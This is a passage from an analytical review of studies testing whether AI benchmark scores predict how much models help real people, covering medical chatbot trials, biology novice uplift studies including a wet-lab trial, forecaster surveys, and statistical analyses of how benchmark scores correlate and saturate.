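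The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also unrealistically consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did, and how often they chose the right course of action was only weakly related.

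Each of these comparisons uses only ten scenarios per model, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. They do show that a high exam score or a successful run with simulated patients doesn't guarantee good results with real ones.

Chang and colleagues had somewhat more success with a simulated user trained on real conversations from their study. On new questions, the simulated user's accuracy correlated at 0.63 with that of real people using GPT-4o, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's score alone. For Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. Building the simulator required thousands of conversations with people, so it reduces the need for human studies but doesn't eliminate it.

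### Biology novices with hours to spare

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more positive result. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They studied whether models let people without training do specialist biology, which could speed up research but also help someone cause harm. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus a choice of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

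In one of the study's two designs, ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked through six sets of written questions over two months. They switched between working with and without models from one task to the next. This within-subject design compares people with themselves, so an unusually able participant can't skew the result. But people may apply what they learned with a model to the next question without one, which would make the benefit of having a model look too small.

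The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Most did one long task at a computer, either with models or without. This between-subject design prevents carry-over between the two conditions, but with about 15 people per task, a few strong programmers in one group could change the result.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. That figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, which gives:

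- Odds ratio: (0.17/0.83) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9
- Risk ratio: 0.17 ÷ 0.05 = 3.4
- Risk difference: 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

Rounding probably explains why the first figure is 3.9 and not 4.16. Taken at face value, "4.16×" would imply accuracy of about 21% with models. The gain is large by any of these measures, and it is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. But novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong on this adjusted average.

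Results varied a lot between tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models raised novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a similar test about work with human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. Novices with several models beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they also had more time. They had up to 90 minutes per question on tests like these two, while the experts had 15 to 30.

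The best models often scored higher on their own than novices did using models. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with models scored higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%. But the study used only 18 questions from that exam, and the team stopped collecting data on it early because some participants found questions from it online.

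Models helped novices on seven of the eight task sets, all but the longest. On that one, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone received the most relevant scientific paper at the start, so models couldn't help by finding it. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions for one subtask, and some models refused to help. This result is therefore weak evidence that models don't help with long tasks, but the study's evidence of a benefit comes from the shorter tasks.

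Some of the study's other weaknesses also affect the headline figure. The researchers assigned the 47 programmers at random, but the other ten participants alternated between conditions, so the order of tasks could have favoured one condition. There is no placebo for a model, so everyone knew which condition they were in. People without models may have given up sooner, especially since most of those doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers. Some participants had worked on testing models or writing prompts, and probably got more out of the models than a typical novice would.

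The outcome was also a score on test questions, though people using the model answered them. The score doesn't show that those people could then do the biology.

### Why models helped in one study and not in another

A little arithmetic helps to explain why novices gained so much in biology and nothing in medicine. Let s be the chance that the model shows the user the right answer, a the chance that the user then adopts it, and b the chance that the user gets the answer anyway when the model doesn't show it. Then:

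user's accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

In the medical study, the chatbot suggested a correct answer in about 69% of cases. Suppose users were right in 20% of the remaining cases. To match the control group's 47%, they would have had to adopt a correct suggestion 59% of the time, and they did so less often. In biology, people without models were right only about 5% of the time. If a model shows the right answer to 40% of questions, users who adopt one in five of those answers reach 8%, even if they get all the other questions wrong.

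So part of the difference comes from how good the alternative was. A search engine and a health service website are decent help with common illnesses, but not with specialist laboratory problems. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the medical results might differ for rare diseases.

Results also depend on how well people use the models. The biology novices had a written question containing the relevant facts, much more time, and several models whose answers they could compare, which should have helped them use the models well. They still had difficulty recognising the right answer. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift* also reports that novices who deferred more to the models did better.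 That makes sense on questions where the models are much more accurate than the user, but someone who defers to a model also accepts its mistakes.

Novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong or incomplete answer or to think of the right follow-up question, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a laboratory trial, also suggests. If so, people with some training should lose less of the model's benefit. Medical students, for example, know which symptoms to mention and can judge whether a suggested disease fits the case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students that fits this idea. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3%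 and zero.

People with more expertise don't always benefit more from AI help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomized trials with physicians. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Physicians can recognise a good answer, but they may trust their own strong opinions over a better suggestion.

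Outside medicine and biology, *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 people in 20 matched pairs who looked for weaknesses in computer systems. Those with a model averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for those without. As a group, they also found more distinct weaknesses, 104 compared with 62. But the people without a model found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. Using the model may have steered people away from some serious problems, or different people may simply have found different things. One comparison isn't enough to show which.

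### What newer models change

The models in these studies date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and exam scores have risen since. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports MedQA scores of 92% to 99% for four current models. Scores on the exam can rise almost no further, and even the earlier scores didn't predict users' results well.

In Bean and colleagues' scenarios, the 2024 models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full text, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much with that task. To help people name more conditions, a newer model would have to do better in conversation, by asking about missing symptoms and making its main conclusion hard to overlook. The models had more room to improve at judging what to do, which they got right only 56% of the time. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help users or just widen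 the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

Newer models still make dangerous mistakes even when the question is stated clearly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes treated urgent cases as less urgent than they were and made major safety errors.

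The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) raise this objection to a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study forced the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, in the exam format and as messages a patient might write. This partial replication is a fairer test of the models, but it did not involve live users, who might forget a symptom or ignore the advice.

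The best evidence that developers can reduce the loss comes from a study with real patients and a fairly old model. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the agent. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, so the user led the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

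The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average, and each of the four beat the version that let the user lead the conversation. Accuracy was similar whether the model asked the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own. A response counted as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a health professional, so accuracy could be measured only for the minority of users who reported one.

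When the model interviews users, it no longer depends on them to volunteer the right facts, which addresses the first of the two losses in the medical study. Breda and colleagues did not measure the second, because they scored the model's list of possible diagnoses and not what users concluded from it. Someone who sees five possible diagnoses still has to decide which one to believe and whether to call an ambulance. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Bean and colleagues with 2026 models and members of the public, which would show whether people now make those decisions better.

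## Do people using a high-scoring model in a laboratory do better?

Laboratory work requires skills that answering biology questions does not, such as keeping cells alive, measuring tiny amounts of liquid and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares a high benchmark score to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well someone will drive.

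By early 2025, models had begun to outscore biologists on written tests of laboratory skill. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who later helped test novices in a real laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

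Active Site picked the models for their high scores on three biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is a fairly direct test of whether such scores predict better laboratory work. People in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The models ran without safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result. Firewalls kept the other group from using AI tools, including the AI-written answers in search engines. In an exit survey, only four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI for help, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

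Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. After a warm-up in measuring liquids, they had four tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production (making a harmless virus) and measuring RNA. Together the tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

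Participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The expected figures in the table come from pilot simulations that the researchers used to decide how many people to recruit.

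| Task | Expected without models | Expected with models | Actual without models | Actual with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, where chance would produce a gap this large in the models' favour about 6% of the time if models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a wider gap that was significant. People with models also succeeded about six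 days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence. But success, speed and number of attempts all favoured the group with models, so the models probably did help with cell culture.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, more people with models than without them completed the step. The exception was the last step of cloning. These results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through to the end of a task. A separate analysis that allows for this estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

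### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

So few people finished the core tasks that one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site acknowledges. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have done better than the other group.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site planned its trial to have 90% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. But only 6.6% of the group without models succeeded, so the trial had much less power than planned. If models doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect the change only 36% of the time. If they tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the trial would detect the change 73% of the time. The trial was therefore likely to find "no significant difference"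 even if models nearly doubled the success rate.

To get a better estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in skill between people and uses results from tasks with more successes to inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, so if 10% of people succeed without AI, about 14% would succeed with it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated chance of any benefit is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

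That ratio is above 1, even though fewer people with models finished the core tasks, because it draws on the other tasks and on partial successes. It is debatable whether these should count. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and much of the information comes from the easier tasks. If models help people look after cells but not assemble DNA, an average over both is weak evidence about who could do the whole job. I think a modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the results, but they are also compatible with no benefit.

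#### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people who predicted the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Without models | With models | Implied risk ratio |
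|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The trial contradicts the forecast success rate much more clearly than the forecast benefit. By the usual formula, four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was far too high. But the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, which is above the 2.25 implied by the overall forecast. Someone who expected models to double the success rate could still reasonably believe that, if they accepted that novices rarely succeed with or without a model.

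The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Yet their forecasts imply a ratio almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32. This may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the results had surprised most of these people.

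### Why the models helped so little

The obvious explanation is that the models gave good advice but novices lacked the tacit knowledge, such as manual skill and judgement, to carry it out. Participants' responses give this some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

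The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half the people without models succeeded at it, and models seem to have helped most with this task. Cloning requires more planning at a computer, which a language model should be able to help with. Active Site expected models to raise the success rate for cloning by 27 percentage points, but they didn't raise it at all.

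Another explanation is weak elicitation. The models may have been able to give the right answers, but novices didn't know how to get them. In the computer-only study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is a natural way to ask whether cells look healthy. Some participants barely used the models. METR points out that the result of a trial like this combines the model's ability with the user's skill, so it may underestimate what people could achieve with more practice or with better tools built on the same models.

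If elicitation were the main problem, one might expect people who used the models more to do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no clear relationship between success and either the amount of text exchanged or the number of pictures uploaded. But people chose how much to ask, and those whose experiments kept failing had more reason to ask, which could hide a real benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill at using the models, since someone can ask a hundred vague questions.

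The last explanation is that the models were wrong. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that models often recommended unsuitable materials for cloning. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but their requests were correct about as often.

### What the transcripts and notebooks show

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the wrong advice more closely. The paper comes from a joint project in which SecureBio and the research institute RAND used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what each person had done.

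The analysis focuses on one step in the cloning task. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This step can be done entirely at a computer, but anyone who got it wrong would fail the task regardless of their laboratory skill.

In the original analysis, 60 people with models requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of the requests as correct. Only 12 of those 56 people (21%) completed the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

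However, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step using each person's notebook record of their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, including the four already counted as wrong in the original analysis. Another four had the right materials but used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who were in a position to succeed at the bench, of whom 12 (41%) did.

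These figures account for everyone in the group with models:

| What happened in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, only 17, or about a quarter, are known to have had a workable plan on their last attempt. Those 17 probably failed because they lacked practical skill. Another 31 used the wrong materials or method, so their plan would have failed however well they carried it out.

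The figure of 41% is best read as an upper limit on how many of the others would have succeeded with a correct plan, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench. Coding only the last attempt could also misclassify some failures. Someone might have started with the right plan, failed because of clumsy technique, blamed the plan and switched to a wrong one. The recoding would then count this as a planning failure, even though it began with poor technique.

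Even so, a rough calculation shows how much the bad plans could have mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. That is 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% in the group without models, so the models would have appeared to make cloning about 1.8 times as likely to succeed. The real effect of better advice would probably have been smaller, for the reasons just given.

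The recoded figures help explain why having a model gave people no advantage on a step where a good answer would have helped a lot. The figures don't show that the models made people worse at cloning, because people without models also had to solve the puzzle and succeeded about as often.

Bad advice and weak elicitation are also hard to separate here. Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to solve the puzzle if given enough information, but a novice may not know what to include. A model may therefore have given a novice a wrong answer when it would have answered an expert correctly.

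#### The same problems with 2026 models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. They also work much better with badly written prompts, which matters because most novices write them. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

That seems likely, but a novice needs more than correct answers from a model. In the ChatBench study of exam questions, users often failed to submit a right answer that the model had given them. A novice in the laboratory would have to recognise good advice, keep to it when an experiment failed for some other reason, and then do the work. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose the puzzle partly because they expected models to be good at it. Better answers to the puzzle may not mean better help with virus production, where only 18% of people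 using models succeeded in 2025.

### Did the benchmarks overstate what the models could do?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments. If tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, the scores could still be accurate. The models would have had the ability the tests were meant to measure, but people would have lost some of the benefit when they tried to use the models' advice.

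The transcript analysis shows that part of the loss occurs earlier, when the model gives its answer. The models scored well on a benchmark of cloning questions that Active Site used to select models, but then gave wrong advice about a cloning problem that required no laboratory work. The chance that the model shows the user the right answer (s in the previous section's formula for a user's accuracy) was much lower than the scores suggested.

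Benchmark questions include the facts needed to answer them, but a novice's questions may not. A high score can therefore reflect how well a model answers an expert while overstating how well it answers a beginner, even if the answer keys are correct and the model has not memorized the questions.

The case that benchmarks overstated how useful mid-2025 models would be to novices is therefore stronger than the trial's main result alone suggests. But it is less safe to assume that benchmarks will also overstate the usefulness of later models. A more knowledgeable chatbot will do little for novices if they fail mainly because they lack practical skill. But if they often fail because the chatbot gives them the wrong plan, a better chatbot could help a lot, perhaps without scoring much higher on benchmarks where scores are already high.

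The trial also differed from the situation that worries biosecurity experts. The work was easier because participants had all the equipment and materials they needed, and Active Site had simplified the cloning task and set each task separately. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions and could not ask another person for help, which made the work harder. The trial provides little evidence about people with some training. METR argues that studies of expert teams are needed too, but will be considerably harder to run.

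### A pilot with ten people

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a more favorable result for the models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which took about three days. Five used only the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1.

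Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least this large in the model's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the group without it, but describes only one additional success, which would make two.

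Experts also gave brief help to participants who got stuck. This let the researchers observe more of the experiment, but the results can't show how many people in either group would have finished without help.

The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its success rates. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, the model often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants also found video and sound distracting and went back to reading text. The mistakes about equipment seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A multiple-choice biology test would be unlikely to reveal these faults.

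Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. Such tasks can be too hard even with AI, as in the Active Site trial, where almost nobody who used AI completed the core tasks either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting people start each one even if they failed the last. This addresses the problem because researchers could then learn something about every stage from every participant.

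### What is known about 2026 models

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of people using 2026 models. After learning the results of the first trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts without the transcript analysis. If newer models reliably solve the cloning puzzle, the 2026 forecast may be too low.

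Recent tests of models without human users show mixed results. In *LabBench* (September 2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the records that existed when the decision was made and had to say what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another test, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments.

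Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking, but most novices would not know what to say. A new trial that included both experienced biologists and novices could show how much of the models' knowledge each group uses.

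## Do static scores predict how models do on other work?

Vaccaro and colleagues' plan to forecast uplift from benchmark scores will work only if a static score can predict how a model does on other work. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, which is the strongest evidence that static scores can do this.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured this tendency using July 2026 data from a public leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Eight benchmarks test academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work, and they include GDPval, a set of tasks from real jobs, and a test of multi-step banking work.

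Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among these, the rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.79, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

### One factor behind many scores

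Factor analysis is a method that psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It assumes that each score depends partly on hidden quantities, called factors, that affect several tests at once, and partly on something specific to that test. With a single factor, the assumption is:

score = loading × factor + specific part

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor. If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if every test had a loading of 0.89, every pair would correlate at about 0.79. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

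The method can't show whether a factor is a general ability or something else that makes some models better across the board, such as a larger training budget.

Researchers also have to choose how many factors to keep. Zhu kept only factors stronger than those that appear by chance in random data of the same size, and only one qualified. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share.

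#### Do the economic benchmarks add anything?

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the other benchmarks miss, and got opposite results.

In the structural test, Zhu removed the effect of release date and then checked whether the four economic benchmarks had enough in common to form a separate factor. They didn't, because again only one factor stood out from random data.

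Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Summarising the eleven with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would produce.

These results conflict less than they seem to. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from random noise, but a small improvement in prediction can still be detected. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. The improvement held for linear methods, which fitted the data best, but methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with one average.

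The study only partly answers the company's question. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the predictors still included the other three, so the 77% doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones.

### Newer and larger models are better at most things

Benchmark scores could agree because newer models tend to score higher across tests. Similarly, shoe size predicts spelling ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Release date and information about model size, without any test scores, explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic scores.

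Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also points out that release date stands in for real improvements in training, so a newer model may score higher on two tests because it is better at both. But if two tests agree mostly because newer models score higher on both, that agreement won't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

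Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines whether model size explains why scores on different tests correlate. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size explains part of the correlation, but models that beat others of similar size on one set still tended to beat them on other sets.

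Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. However, that analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for the way they level off near the top and bottom of a test. Rescaling them without including size gave almost the same result, with a largest factor of 41%, so the drop seems to come from the rescaling rather than the adjustment for size.

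### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the agreement between tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

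A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on this scale and the older GPT-4o at 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o. On an easier one with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, both would score above 99%, too close to tell the models apart.

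No benchmark suits both the weakest and the strongest models, but many models have taken several benchmarks of different difficulty. These overlaps let the researchers place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if the two never took the same test. The original analysis used 1,324 scores to link 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

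The overall result doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks go into it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the index and one built from a different set of benchmarks.

A single index score hides some differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A programmer who chose a model by the index alone could therefore miss one that is better for coding.

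The index also predicts METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. For those remaining models, the index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. This is useful because the time-horizon tasks are longer than typical benchmark questions. But models also do these tasks without human help, so the result still links one kind of test to another.

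### Models that score about the same

Correlations also shrink when the models are similar. A correlation depends on how widely the scores vary, and the studies above mix strong models with weak ones. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. If r is the correlation among all models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread in scores, the correlation within the group should be:

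r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. Take Zhu's average of 0.79, treated here as an ordinary correlation for the sake of illustration, and halve the spread:

r′ = (0.79 × 0.5)/√(1 − 0.624 + 0.156) ≈ 0.54

One test explains about 62% of the variation in the other when their correlation is 0.79, but only 29% when it is 0.54. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the tests put a random pair of models in the same order about 79% of the time at a correlation of 0.79 and 68% of the time at 0.54, compared with 50% by chance. If the group has only a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.31 and the tests put about 60% of pairs in the same order.

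*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared models' total scores on five benchmarks with how helpful their answers were, as judged by another AI model trained to imitate people's preferences. The correlation was 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. Among those with at least 70 billion, it was 0.15, and the totals put pairs of models in the right order 54% of the time. Range restriction would produce this kind of drop, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

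The same benchmarks contained much more information than their total scores. Gutierrez and colleagues gave more weight to the questions that best predicted the judge's preferences among smaller models. With these weights, the benchmarks ranked 78% of pairs of the largest models correctly. With a different judge of helpfulness, the figure was only 62%. The method normally needs about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, and the weights have not yet been shown to predict the preferences of real users.

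#### Saturation

On a saturated benchmark, the leading models' scores have almost no spread left. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. They measured the gap between the best model and the fifth best, then divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. Their saturation index is:

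S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap in standard errors. The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7.

The figure of 29, or "nearly half", is generous because it depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They treated a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 88%. If all 400 questions count, the gap is 1.9 standard errors and S is low, at 0.03. If the test counts as having 20 questions, the gap is 0.4 standard errors and S is high, at 0.84. Akhtar and colleagues found that changing this method barely affects how benchmarks rank by saturation, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the study's five saturation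 bands.

The index also can't distinguish a test that the best models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 30%. The second test may become useful again when models improve.

About 55% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private.

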